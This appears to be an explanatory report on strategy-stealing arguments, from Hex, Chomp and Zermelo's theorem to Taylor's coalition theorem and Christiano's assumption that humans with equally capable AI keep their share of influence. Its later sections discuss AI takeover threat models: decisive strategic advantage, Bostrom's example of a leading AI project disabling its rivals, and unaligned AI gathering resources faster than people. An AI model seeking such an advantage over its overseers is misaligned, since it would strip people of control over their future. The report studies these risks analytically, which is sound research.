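# Strategy-stealing arguments and whether an advanced AI can be shown to gain no decisive advantage

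## Games, strategies and decisive advantage

A strategy-stealing argument is a proof in game theory that one player cannot have a winning strategy, because the other player could use it too. Mathematicians have long applied such arguments to board games. Since 2019, some AI researchers, starting with Paul Christiano, have used a looser form to argue that people who hold most of the world's resources, and have AI as good as any rival's, need not lose their share of influence to an AI with other aims. How much the strict form supports the looser one depends on some definitions.

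The strict form concerns games in which two players take turns. Such a game has finitely many positions, always ends, involves no chance, and has perfect information, meaning that both players can see everything that has happened so far. Chess, checkers and Othello all qualify, given rules that stop a chess game from going on forever. In his lecture notes *Game Theory*, the mathematician Thomas Ferguson points out that these conditions exclude backgammon and poker because they involve chance, Battleship because players hide their moves, and rock-paper-scissors because players move simultaneously.

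A strategy here is a rule that specifies what a player does in every position they could face, including positions that no sensible opponent would bring about. A plan such as "attack on the left" is too incomplete to count as a strategy. A winning strategy wins whatever the opponent does.

The games are also zero-sum, meaning one side's gain equals the other side's loss. If a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the two players' scores add up to zero. The value of a game is the result when both sides play as well as possible.

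### Working backward from the end

Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

With 1 or 2 counters left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With 3 left, the player to move must leave 1 or 2, and the opponent can take the rest and win. A player facing 4 or 5 can therefore win by taking one or two respectively, which leaves the opponent with 3. From 6, every move leaves 4 or 5, so the player to move loses again if the opponent plays correctly. The pattern repeats, so with correct play on both sides, the player to move loses from multiples of three and wins from every other number. The winning strategy is to leave a multiple of three, then take two whenever the opponent takes one and one whenever the opponent takes two.

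This method of reasoning from the final positions back to the opening is called backward induction. It works even when the pattern of losing positions is hard to guess from the rules. In another of Ferguson's examples, a player may take one, three or four counters, and the losing heaps are those that leave a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by seven.

The same procedure covers every game of the kind defined above, once draws have a label of their own. Write v(p) for the value of a position p to the first player, so that v(p) is +1, 0 or −1. The rules settle v at every final position. At any other position,

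v(p) = the largest v(q) if the first player is to move,
v(p) = the smallest v(q) if the second player is to move,

where q runs over the positions that one legal move can reach. Because play always ends, these two lines eventually give a value to every position, the opening one included. If the opening is worth +1, the first player can force a win by always moving to another position worth +1. If it is worth −1, the second player can do the same in reverse. If it is worth 0, each player can hold the other to a draw. There is no fourth case.

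That three-way result is called Zermelo's theorem, after the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. The theorem doesn't determine which of the three cases applies to a given game, and it doesn't imply that moving first is an advantage. In the counter game, for example, the second player can force a win from a heap of 21. The result can fail when its conditions aren't met. In rock-paper-scissors, every choice loses to some reply, so neither player has a choice that forces a win or even a draw.

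Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated Zermelo's paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and found that he did not use backward induction, though textbooks often credit him with that as well. Zermelo wanted to define a "winning position" without appealing to an imaginary perfect player, and to find out how long a forced win could take. He argued that it never takes more moves than the game has positions, because a longer win would have to repeat a position and the winner could have cut out the loop. Dénes Kőnig noticed a gap in this argument, since the opponent might behave differently the second time round, and László Kalmár later closed it. According to Schwalbe and Walker, Kalmár also gave the clear win, loss or draw statement that now carries Zermelo's name, in 1928/29, while backward induction seems to have first appeared in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944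 book. Zermelo was modest about his work, writing at the start of the paper that his considerations did not deal with "any method of practical play".

### Existing, finding, playing

Zermelo's caveat matters because people easily confuse three claims: that a winning strategy exists, that somebody can find it, and that an actual player will play it. A winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it, and even if somebody can find it, an actual player may not play it.

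In the counter game, a good strategy that is known to exist is also easy to find. A heap of 21 allows 2<sup>20</sup> rules that assign a legal move to every heap size, a little over a million, but backward induction finds a good one by examining only 21 heaps. This is harder in bigger games. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) puts the number of possible Othello games at about 10<sup>58</sup> and the number of possible positions at about 10<sup>28</sup>, too many to evaluate one by one. Takizawa instead modified an existing Othello program and ran it on a supercomputer, using search methods that skip any branch that cannot change the answer. The search showed that the opening position is a draw, which expert players had expected from experience alone.

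Researchers distinguish three grades of solution to a game, which separate proving that a strategy exists from finding one. A game is "ultra-weakly" solved when someone has proved its value without having a strategy that achieves it. Strategy-stealing proofs are of this kind. A game is "weakly" solved when a strategy is known from the opening position and a computer can carry it out with reasonable resources. Takizawa's result is a weak solution and comes with a program that never loses. A "strong" solution covers every possible position, including those a player reaches only by blundering. Takizawa also noted that the superhuman programs for chess, Go and shogi meet none of these standards, since they beat every human but do not play perfectly.

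A player can therefore know the value of a game without playing well enough to win, and vice versa. The value can even mislead a player who doesn't play perfectly. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014), a study of an old board game and its variants, describes many positions that are draws in theory but leave one side a single small mistake away from a loss.

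*Epiphany in the game of 21* (2010), by Martin Dufwenberg, Ramya Sundaram and David Butler, tested how people play a game whose winning strategy can be stated in one line. Players took turns counting upward from zero by one or two, and whoever reached 21 won. This is the counter game with a heap of 21, and the second player can always win. According to the economics blog post *How and when we develop our strategic reasoning* (2021), second players made every move correctly in only 49 of 179 games, or 27%. In the first round of the sessions that opened with this game, 2 of 20 did so. Practice on a shorter version, a race to 6, helped. Second players who had started with it later played the long game perfectly 37% of the time, compared with 21% for those who had not.

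Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov (2010), in *Experience and insight in the Race game*, gave people more practice. Their 72 subjects moved a marker along 15 squares, one to three squares at a time, for 20 rounds, and whoever won more rounds received money. On the first move, 59% made an error, compared with 66% expected from random play. In the last round, the whole group made one error in 145 moves from winning positions. By losing, subjects rediscovered backward induction, learning the game from the end to the beginning. They never missed a win that was one move away, soon learned the positions just before that, and took longest to learn the opening, where they erred on about a third of their moves across the whole session.

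These are small games with quick feedback and a rule that anyone can check once they have seen it, so they are about as easy to learn as they could be. Even so, people often didn't follow the strategy in the first few rounds. If a game allowed only one round, only this early play would count.

### Ahead, and decisively ahead

Worries about advanced AI are usually about something stronger than one system outperforming the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this the standard name, "decisive strategic advantage", in *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This report uses the shorter term "decisive advantage" for the same thing, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else. The definition concerns what the holder could do, and Bostrom treats whether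 the holder would do it as a separate question.

A technological lead does not always bring world domination. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to build, including the fission bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile, and found that the runner-up trailed by between one month and five years. The United States had the fission bomb about four years before the Soviet Union but did not come to rule the world. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, readers disagreed about whether it could have. One thought an early attack with the first few bombs might have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942, and that the destruction of a few more cities would not have defeated it.

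Whether a lead is decisive depends on the pace of progress as well as the length of the lead. Bostrom gives an example in which a short lead might be enough. Suppose that an AI project needs a year to go from human-level ability to far beyond it, and that its nearest rival starts six months later. Progress is slow for the first nine months, because people still do most of the work of improving the system. The system then does most of that work itself and finishes in three more months. The leader therefore finishes at month twelve, while the rival's progress doesn't speed up until month fifteen. For those three months the leader's system is vastly more capable than the rival's, and Bostrom thinks the leader could use the time to disable its competitors for good. If progress were even, the same six-month lead might matter very little. The example depends on the late acceleration, which Bostrom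 called a serious possibility.

A project's size also does not settle whether it could gain a decisive advantage. In the same reading group, Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive, and wrote that it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Another reader objected that a group could dominate the world without outproducing it, since control of a well-chosen part, such as the armies, could be enough. A third cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men brought down states of millions. Others pointed out that the Spaniards also benefited from epidemics, hostages and many local allies. Even so, the conquests are hard to explain by comparing resources alone.

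Whether a technology gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage depends on the circumstances. As the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* stresses, a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. Domination can also be harder to achieve than destruction, because the winner may have to be safe from every later attack. Nuclear weapons make that much harder. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race between states to build AI far beyond human ability, argues that such an AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

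Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, makes Bostrom's term more specific and gives the definition closest to game theory. An agent has a decisive strategic advantage when it has effective countermeasures against all possible moves by its opponents, which is very nearly a winning strategy. Takahashi therefore argues that it would not be enough for an AI to reason better and react faster than everyone else. Many prediction problems become exponentially harder as they grow, so a large increase in computing power may improve foresight only slightly, and an agent might need orders of magnitude more computing power than any rival to be sure of not being outwitted. Takahashi does allow that a lead gained by chance could become permanent if its holder used it before the others caught up.

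The players can include aligned AIs, which pursue what their users want, and unaligned AIs, which pursue something else. Neither term describes how capable the system is. An unaligned AI might seek influence for ends that nobody chose, and its opponents would then be people in general and any aligned AI they have. But an aligned AI can also threaten most people if its users are a small group who want power over the rest.

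A decisive advantage resembles a winning strategy that starts from the current state of the world. For certain board games, a short proof shows that one side has no winning strategy. The world is much less orderly than these games. It has many players, who hide most of what they do, it has no agreed last move, and in a war everyone can lose. Could a similar argument show that an advanced AI gains no decisive advantage over people or institutions?

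## What strategy stealing proves in finite two-player games

The original strategy-stealing proof concerns Hex, a game on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, usually 11 by 11. Red owns one pair of opposite sides and Blue owns the other. Red goes first, and the players take turns placing a stone of their own color on any empty cell. Stones never move or leave the board. Whoever joins their two sides with a chain of their stones wins.

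The Danish engineer and poet Piet Hein invented Hex in 1942 and published it in the newspaper *Politiken* as Polygon. John Nash, then a graduate student at Princeton, reinvented it in 1948. According to John Watkins's review of *Hex, inside and out* (2019), a history of the game by Ryan Hayward and Bjarne Toft, Nash had proved by 1949 that Hex cannot end in a draw and that the first player can always win on a board with equal sides. He wrote up the argument in a 1952 report for the RAND Corporation, which the Chessprogramming Wiki lists as *Some Games and Machines for Playing Them*. Most people first heard of Hex from Martin Gardner's July 1957 column in *Scientific American*, which credited Nash with the result.

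### The Hex proof

Nash's argument relies on Hex having no draws. Blue can cut Red off completely only with stones that form a chain between Blue's sides, according to MathWorld. This looks obvious but is hard to prove, and it is equivalent to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem in topology. Hein chose hexagonal cells because he wanted a game without draws, according to *twist and turn*, Hayward's (2011) slides on the game's history.

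The rest of the proof is short. Lagarias and Sleator, in *Who Wins Misère Hex?*, set it out roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that Blue, who moves second, has a winning strategy. Call it S.
2. Red places a stone on any cell and then imagines that the cell is still empty. On the imagined board Blue is about to open the game, so Red is now in the second player's position.
3. Red answers each of Blue's moves as S would, reflected so that the chain joins Red's sides instead of Blue's.
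4. At some point S may call for the cell that Red imagines to be empty. Red already has a stone there, so Red plays on any other empty cell and imagines that one to be empty instead.
5. S wins whatever the opponent does, so Red wins on the imagined board. The real board has the same stones plus one extra red stone, which cannot break a red chain. Red therefore wins the real game as well.

The real board may fill up while the imagined board still has one empty cell. S leads to a win whichever player is due to take that cell, and Red already holds it on the real board.

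So if Blue had a winning strategy, Red would have one too. The players cannot both win, so Blue has no winning strategy. Hex has no draws, so by Zermelo's theorem Red can force a win.

The proof shows that some opening wins for Red but not which one, and Red cannot use its steps as instructions for play. Step 3 requires S, and the conclusion is that S does not exist. Step 2 lets Red open anywhere, but according to Hayward's slides, opening in one of the board's two sharp corners loses.

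### Tic-tac-toe and other races

The same argument gives a weaker result in tic-tac-toe. Suppose O, who moves second, had a winning strategy. X could mark any square, ignore that mark, and then play O's strategy, marking any empty square whenever the strategy called for one X had already taken. An extra X can only help X complete a line, so X would win too, which is impossible. But the board can fill up without either side completing a line, so the argument rules out a winning strategy for O and leaves open whether X has one or the game is a draw with best play. Proving that it is a draw requires working through the positions.

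József Beck, who wrote a standard book on such games, credits Hales and Jewett (1963) with first publishing the method, in *Regularity and positional games*. They studied tic-tac-toe on boards of any side length and in any number of dimensions. They proved that for each side length, there is a number of dimensions beyond which every way of filling the board with two kinds of mark produces a complete line. Draws are then impossible, and the first player must have a winning strategy. Determining which boards are large enough is much harder. Golomb and Hales (2002), in *Hypercube Tic-Tac-Toe*, wrote that they believed each number of dimensions has a critical side length, below which the first player can force a win and at or above which the second player can hold a draw.

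Tic-tac-toe is an example of a strong game, in which two players take turns claiming items from a board and the first to hold every item in a winning set wins. *Positional Games* (2014), a survey of the field, states that the first player can guarantee at least a draw in any strong game, and a win if no final position is a draw.

One such game starts with six points. The players take turns drawing a line between two of them, each in their own color, and the first to complete a triangle in their color wins. Any way of coloring all the lines among six points with two colors produces a triangle of a single color, so the game can't end in a draw and the first player can force a win. With five points, a drawn final position exists, and the theorem guarantees the first player only at least a draw. But Hefetz, Kusch and colleagues (2016) point out in *Strong Ramsey Games* that the first player can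 force a win with five points too. Ruling out draws is therefore sufficient for a first-player win, but not always necessary.

### A different proof for Chomp

In Chomp, two players share a rectangular chocolate bar. On each turn, a player picks a square and eats it together with everything above it and to its right. The bottom-left square is poisoned, and whoever eats it loses. The game ends after finitely many bites and cannot end in a draw, so one of the players has a winning strategy.

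Peres (2011), in *Game Theory, Alive*, gives the proof that the first player can always win Chomp if the bar has more than one square. The smallest possible first bite takes only the top-right square. If that bite wins, the first player can take it. If it doesn't, the opponent has a winning reply. Every bite from the full bar includes the top-right square, so the first player could have opened with that reply instead, leaving the same chocolate and winning.

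In the Hex proof, Red takes over a strategy for the whole game, while the first player in Chomp takes over only one reply. The Chomp proof doesn't need to show that an extra stone is harmless, because the larger bite leaves the same position whether or not the smallest bite came first. The proof does not show that the smallest bite is a good opening move. Peres notes that it wins on a two-by-three bar but not on a three-by-three one.

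In *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, Bodwin and Grossman (2019) treat Hex and Chomp as models of the two main types of strategy-stealing argument. The Chomp type covers any game of removing items in which one possible opening move removes only items that every other opening move also removes. Bodwin and Grossman also prove that finding a winning first move is, in general, extremely hard for both types.

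### When an extra move does harm

Both proofs require that the first player can either make a harmless move or replace it with a larger one. Neither is possible in chess. A player is in zugzwang when every legal move makes their position worse but they would be safe if they could pass. An extra move can therefore hurt the player who has it, so White cannot simply waste a move and then play as Black would.

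Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, showed in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that the argument works for chess if players may pass. If White has a winning move in the opening position, White plays it. If not, White passes. Black then faces the same position in mirror image and has no winning move either, so White can get at least a draw. This proof has the same form as the one for Chomp, with the pass in place of the smallest bite, and it was published two years before Nash wrote up the Hex result. The proof doesn't settle ordinary chess, where players can't pass. White wins more often than Black in practice, but that is evidence about the people playing and doesn't rule out a forced win for Black.

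The counter game, which the second player wins from a heap of 21, shows what can happen when the condition fails. Suppose the first player takes one counter and the opponent takes two, leaving 18. To steal that reply, as in Chomp, the first player would have to take three counters at the start, which the rules forbid. The first player also cannot ignore the opening move, as in Hex, because it has changed the size of the heap. If the first player alone could pass, and only once, the first player would win by passing at 21, since the opponent would then have to move from a losing heap.

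An extra stone can be harmful in Misère Hex, where whoever connects their own two sides loses. The first player can win when the number of cells along a side is even, and the second player can win when it is odd. Robert Winder discovered this in the 1950s but never published a proof. Lagarias and Sleator proved it with an adapted version of the imagined board, which shows that the losing player can always delay the end until every cell is full. Whoever places the last stone then loses, and on a board with an odd number of cells that is the first player.

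### An extra way to win

Unlike an extra stone, which belongs to one player, an extra winning set in a strong game gives both players a new way to win. Beck noticed that adding one can turn a first-player win into a draw, which he called the "extra set paradox".

The first player can force a win in a game with seven cells: a root, a left branch with tips 1 and 2, and a right branch with tips 3 and 4. To win, a player must be the first to hold the root, one branch and a tip on that branch. The first player takes the root, waits for the opponent to play on one side, and then takes the branch on the other side. The first player can then win by taking either tip on that branch, and the opponent can block only one.

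Now let tips 1 and 3 together also count as a win. If the first player takes the root, the second player takes tip 1, and the first player has to block at tip 3. The first player now threatens to win by taking the right branch, so the second player takes it. The first player can then win only with the left branch and tip 2, which the second player can also block. The other openings do no better, so the game is a draw.

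The second player never completes the extra pair, but the threat to do so forces the first player to use a move blocking it at a bad moment. Strategy stealing still applies to the larger game, so the second player cannot force a win. However, the paradox shows that a proven first-player win in a simplified game may not survive when the game gains more ways of winning, even if both players can use them equally.

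### Unequal sides

In step 3 of the Hex proof, Red can reflect Blue's strategy across the board because the board looks the same from both players' sides. If the board has n rows and n+1 columns, one player has a shorter distance to cross and can win even when moving second. Hayward's slides describe a machine that Shannon built as a practical joke, which always won on a seven-by-eight board disguised to look regular.

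Go starts from an empty board, and players may pass. Without compensation points, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could pass and use it. Since the 1930s, however, the second player has usually received points for moving second. A first player who passes still doesn't get those points, so the argument no longer applies. The second player would certainly win with enough points, but the first player might win with very few, and strategy stealing can't be used to find the boundary.

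Hex players can also offset the first-move advantage with the swap rule. *Hex Information*, a page by the computer games association ICGA, explains that after the first stone is placed, the second player may take it over in the mirror-image position. With this option, the second player, rather than the first, has a winning strategy. Hex has no draws, so once a stone is on the board, one side can force a win, and the second player can choose to be that side. The first player's best opening is therefore one that makes the choice as difficult as possible.

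Bodwin and Grossman use a similar construction to show that the argument sometimes needs little symmetry. If one person can choose which side to play in a two-player game without draws, that person can win, however lopsided the game is. Equal positions ensure that a player can do whatever the opponent could have done, and so does a free choice of sides, but an unequal game without that choice does not ensure it.

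### Boards that never run out

Hefetz and colleagues studied whether the first player can still win on an infinite board. In their games, players take turns claiming groups of points, and the first to build a copy of a fixed pattern wins. In the triangle game, for example, each group is a pair. For every such pattern, a large enough finite board has no draws, so strategy stealing shows that the first player can win.

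On an infinite board, strategy stealing still rules out a win for the second player, and any complete coloring of the board would still contain the pattern in one color. These two facts do not guarantee that the first player wins. Hefetz and colleagues constructed a pattern, made of groups of five points, for which the first player wins on every sufficiently large finite board but the game on the infinite board is a draw.

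The second player gets the draw by making threats forever. One point in the pattern belongs to exactly two of its groups. The second player first builds everything except that point and those two groups, then blocks any threats the first player has made. After that, the second player picks an unused point and claims one of the two missing groups. This threatens to complete the pattern on the next turn, so the first player has to claim the other group. The second player then repeats this with another unused point. Hefetz and colleagues chose the pattern so that these forced replies never give the first player a threat. The second player can continue forever only on an infinite board, because a finite one eventually runs out of unused points.

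The result also matters for large finite boards. *Strong Ramsey Games in Unbounded Time* (2017) states that the first player cannot win this game in bounded time, meaning that no fixed number of moves is enough on all boards. The win that strategy stealing guarantees may therefore take more and more moves as the board grows.

The same 2017 paper also found a pattern made of ordinary pairs that leads to a draw when the board consists of two separate infinite parts. Bowler and Ortmüller (2025), in *$\mathcal{R}(K_{\aleph_0},\hat{K}_{2,3})$ is a win for Player 1*, found a small pattern for which the first player wins on a single infinite board, but they had to supply the winning strategy to prove it. In all these games, strategy stealing proves only that the second player has no winning strategy.

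### Moving at the same time

When players move simultaneously, neither moves first, so the argument takes another form. In rock-paper-scissors, every choice can be beaten, but a player can choose at random, using a mixed strategy that gives each option a probability. The players then care about their average score.

Suppose both players have the same finite list of options. Write a(i, j) for the score of a player who chooses option i against an opponent who chooses j. The game is zero-sum, so the opponent scores −a(i, j). It is symmetric if exchanging the two players' choices exchanges their scores:

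a(j, i) = −a(i, j) for all options i and j.

If one player uses the mixed strategy p and the opponent independently uses q, the first of them has an average score of

E(p, q) = the sum of p(i) × q(j) × a(i, j) over all i and j.

The symmetry condition also holds for average payoffs, so E(q, p) = −E(p, q). If both players use the same mixed strategy p, then E(p, p) = −E(p, p), which means E(p, p) = 0. Either player can therefore break even on average by using the same mixed strategy as the other, so neither has a mixed strategy that guarantees an average payoff above zero.

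That gives an upper limit, but proving that each side can also guarantee at least zero requires John von Neumann's minimax theorem, by which every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options has a value V. One player can guarantee an average of at least V, and the other can hold that player to at most V. In a symmetric game, V cannot be positive, because nobody can guarantee more than zero. It cannot be negative either, because the other player could then guarantee more than zero. So V = 0, and each side has a mixed strategy that at least breaks even on average against any strategy the opponent uses. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose each option with probability 1/3.

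The list of options has to be finite here too. Suppose each player writes down a whole number and the larger number wins. The game is symmetric, and a player who matches the opponent's probabilities still breaks even. But no mixed strategy guarantees breaking even against every opponent, because someone who knows the probabilities can pick a number large enough to win almost every time.

A game with turns also becomes symmetric if the players toss a coin to decide who goes first. Suppose the first player can force a win, as in Hex. Before the toss, each player has an even chance of going first, so the value of the game is zero. After the toss, whoever won it can force a win. A value of zero at the start therefore doesn't rule out one side having a complete advantage a moment later.

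### What the proofs limit

In a finite game that meets the conditions for stealing, the second player has no strategy that always wins. By Zermelo's theorem, the first player therefore has a strategy that never loses. In a symmetric simultaneous game with finitely many options, each player can guarantee an average payoff of zero, but no more. All of these results concern what a player can achieve against the best possible opponent.

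Shannon described how two players with unlimited intellect, Mr. A and Mr. B, would play chess. They sit down, draw for colors and look at the pieces. Then one of them resigns, or one offers a draw and the other accepts. For them "a smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one". But a human beginner who plays White under Shannon's rules will lose to a grandmaster, even though the beginner could in theory avoid losing. The grandmaster only needs a strategy that beats this beginner, not one that beats every possible White player.

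Copying a stronger player does not always work either. In Hex, the proof requires that Red copy a strategy that beats every opposing strategy. If Blue's strategy is only very good, it may have a weakness that Blue can exploit when Red uses it, and Red's extra stone may not make up for that. In a symmetric simultaneous game, copying the opponent's mixed strategy p gives an expected payoff of zero even when p is poor, because E(p, p) is zero for every p. But the copier has to know the opponent's probabilities and use them. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who always chooses paper, even though the value of the game is zero.

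## The view that a majority with equally capable AI keeps its share

In a symmetric simultaneous game, a player who copies the opponent's mixed strategy breaks even on average. The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor extended this result to groups of players in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. Christiano's argument about AI builds on Taylor's theorem.

### Copying in groups

In Taylor's games, the players divide a fixed total of 1. They choose their actions at the same time, and each receives a share of zero or more. The shares can also depend on a fact about the world, X, that some or all of the players don't know. The games are symmetric, so players who exchanged actions would also exchange shares. A coalition is a group of players who choose their actions together, and its policy is a mixed strategy that picks an action for every member.

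Suppose coalition C faces coalition D and has at least k times as many members, where k is a whole number. Taylor proved that if C knows D's policy, C can choose a policy that gives it an expected share of at least k/(k+1), whatever X is.

1. C forms k groups, each as large as D. Any players left over may do as they like.
2. Each group draws its actions from D's policy, independently of D and of the other groups.
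3. There are now k+1 groups of the same size using the same policy. Because the game is symmetric, they all expect the same share. Call it d.
4. The shares add up to 1 and nobody's share is negative, so (k+1) × d is at most 1, and d is at most 1/(k+1).
5. C receives everything that D does not, so C expects at least 1 − 1/(k+1), which is k/(k+1).

With 99 people against one AI, k is 99. Each person copies the AI's policy, so each of the 100 players expects 1%, and the people together expect 99%.

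Copying can make up for a lack of knowledge. Suppose the whole prize lies at one of ten sites, the players who go there divide it equally, and only the AI knows which site it is. If the 99 people choose sites at random, about a tenth of them choose the right one, and the AI's expected share is about 10%. If they copy the AI's choice, even without knowing why it chose that site, they all end up at the right one and the AI's share is 1%.

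However, the 99% is an average. If the players were competing for a prize that only one could have, the people would have a 99% chance of getting all of it and a 1% chance of getting none. Under the theorem, this gamble counts the same as a guaranteed 99% share.

The theorem guarantees nothing for a coalition smaller than its opponents, and Taylor used another game to show that such a coalition can end up with almost nothing. Each player names a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and those who name the most popular number divide the total equally. A majority can pick a number at random and have all its members name it. Each outsider then has one chance in 1,000 of naming the same number, so the outsiders' combined expected share is at most 0.1% of the total, even if they make up 49% of the players.

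That trick works only while the majority keeps its number secret, and Taylor noted that a small coalition may find it easier to spy on a large one than the other way round. The copying proof doesn't depend on secrecy. The members of each copying group have to coordinate only with one another, as the members of D do.

### Players left over

The guarantee of k/(k+1) can be lower than a coalition's share of the players, because k must be a whole number. A reader of Taylor's post first took the theorem to mean that a majority can always at least break even, then realized that a majority can lose.

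Five players each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular colour pays 1, and the players who chose the other colour split the money equally. If everyone chooses the same colour, nobody pays.

Two of the players form a coalition and choose different colours. The other three can then do one of two things:

- **All three choose the same colour, say blue.** Four players are on blue and one is on red. The player on red collects 4 and that player's partner pays 1, so the pair gains 3 and the three lose 3.
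- **Two choose blue and one chooses red.** Three players are on blue and pay 1 each, and the two on red collect 1.5 each. The pair gains 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the three lose 0.5.

Choosing two reds and one blue gives the same result as the second case. The three therefore lose at least 0.5, even if they see the pair's choices first.

Adding 1 to every player's result and dividing by 5 turns this into a game with a fixed total of 1. The three players then get at most (3 − 0.5)/5 = 50% of the total, although they make up 60% of the players. Taylor's theorem guarantees them exactly 50%, because three players can form only one group of two, so k is 1 and k/(k+1) is one half. No better general guarantee is possible for three players against two.

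When two of the three copy the pair, those two also gain 0.5, and the third player loses 1. The theorem covers only the coalition's total, so the third player depends on the other two to share what they win. With seven players, a coalition of four can put two members on each colour and come out ahead of the other three whatever they do, so being in the majority does not itself cause the loss.

In larger versions of the game, with more colours, the majority can have a share of the players as close to two-thirds as desired and still get only half of the total. The problem shrinks when the opposing coalition is small. A coalition with 97% of the players, facing one with 3%, can form 32 groups of the opponents' size and expect at least 32/33 of the total, which is just under 97%. The players left over after forming such groups therefore matter in a close contest but hardly at all at 99 against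 1, the case Christiano considered.

### Christiano's assumption

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagined a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of the resources and people control the rest. People might hope that, on average, at least 99% of the universe's resources would then go to things they like. Taylor's theorem implies this outcome if people could divide into 99 groups that each acquired influence as effectively as the AI.

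The strategy-stealing assumption is that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. People would have to carry out this strategy, unlike the stolen strategy in the Hex proof, which turns out not to exist.

Taylor's theorem also requires a fixed total, and Christiano argued that the total is roughly fixed in the long run. How much anybody can eventually do depends mostly on distant stars, which nobody can yet affect. Expanding into space sooner would put more of them within reach, but present decisions change the timing by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. Christiano also expected groups with different aims to move toward arrangements that waste little, because everyone could gain by changing a wasteful one, though he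 noted that bargaining can fail. If he is right, present decisions mostly affect how much weight each set of preferences gets, unless they lead to extinction.

Controlling resources is one of the main ways to give one's preferences weight, and it is where copying looks easiest. An aligned AI could make money in any way an unaligned AI does and send it to a different account. The purpose of the money doesn't affect how one earns it, and Christiano thought the same was true of most ways of gathering resources.

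Some strategies work by helping other people who share one's aims. A group can copy these only if its own aims are at least as common, so a majority can copy a minority but not the reverse. Other strategies don't involve resources. Christiano's example is a parliament with obscure rules that happen to favour one set of values. The other side can't exploit those rules in the same way, though a large enough group might be able to set up a different parliament.

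The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can decide now what every ton of metal is for, whereas people would want to acquire the metal and decide its use later. In the comments on his post, Christiano explained that the instruction to an aligned AI would therefore be something closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Telling the AI to start a car company because car companies are profitable would limit it to its user's own business sense.

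He wrote that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, provided that people then look at each way it could fail, and he listed eleven such ways. By "assumption" he meant a premise for other arguments, such as an argument that a particular AI design would lead to an acceptable outcome if strategy stealing worked.

Wei Dai, whom Christiano credited with two of the eleven objections, replied that even if people capture their full share of influence, the outcome is acceptable only if that influence lets them get most of what they value. Someone could accept that people will capture their share but reject this further premise, for instance because they think people will use their share badly.

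### What alignment would have to achieve

If the assumption holds, an aligned AI only has to gather influence as effectively as an unaligned AI would and leave its users in control of that influence. It doesn't have to know what people ultimately want. Christiano described this as a lower set of goalposts for alignment and as an important part of why he thought the problem could be solved.

The standard for alignment is lower only in what the AI has to understand about human values. In the comments, Christiano described an AI whose judgment of which resources are worth having would reflect everything that unaligned AIs know about them. A system that was safe only because it was slower or avoided useful plans its users couldn't follow would not be good enough. If people can build capable AI but can't align it, they may have no equivalent of the unaligned AI's strategies. Christiano considered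 this the most important way the strategy-stealing assumption is likely to fail.

His argument also assumes that people start with 99% of the resources. If they handed most of their resources to unaligned systems before discovering the problem, they would be the minority, and the theorem would not guarantee them anything. The view is therefore most reassuring if people notice the problem early, while unaligned systems still control few resources.

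### The growth argument

Mark Xu's *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* reaches the same conclusion by starting from a world in which people hold all the power, meaning flexible influence over the future. To lose all of it to AI, people would first have to give some away by mistake, as an investor might lose money in a Ponzi scheme. But an investor who loses half their money this way still has the other half. Xu considered losing half of humanity's power very bad, but not an existential catastrophe.

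A total loss would therefore also require the AI's power to grow faster than people's. Xu used strategy stealing to argue that this need not happen. If the AI has 10% of the power, people can divide their 90% into nine parts, each as large as the AI's, and have each part copy the AI. By symmetry, each part should grow as fast as the AI on average, and people should keep their 90%. Similarly, a hedge fund that accidentally gave a tenth of its money to a rival could divide the rest into nine smaller funds that copy the rival's investments.

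The argument depends heavily on the growth rates being equal. Xu gave the example of two investors who start with the same amount. One doubles their money every year and the other triples it, so the second eventually owns almost all of their combined money. The same happens, but later, if the faster investor starts with very little.

Suppose that an AI starts with 1% of all resources and triples its holdings every year, while people start with 99% and double theirs. Each year, the ratio of the AI's holdings to people's rises by a factor of 3/2. After t years, the AI's share is

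1.5<sup>t</sup> / (99 + 1.5<sup>t</sup>).

The AI's share is about 7% after five years, 37% after ten and 97% after twenty. It reaches 50% when 1.5<sup>t</sup> = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln 1.5, or about 11.3 years.

The table shows how long an AI would take to match people's holdings from other starting points and at other growth rates. "Gains 10% a year" means that the ratio of the AI's holdings to people's rises by 10% each year.

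| AI's starting share | Gains 50% a year | Gains 10% a year | Gains 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 23 years | 221 years |
| 1% | 11 years | 48 years | 462 years |
| 0.01% | 23 years | 97 years | 926 years |

A larger majority gains little time. Cutting the AI's starting share a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, only doubles the time it takes to catch up. A small but lasting difference in growth rates matters much more.

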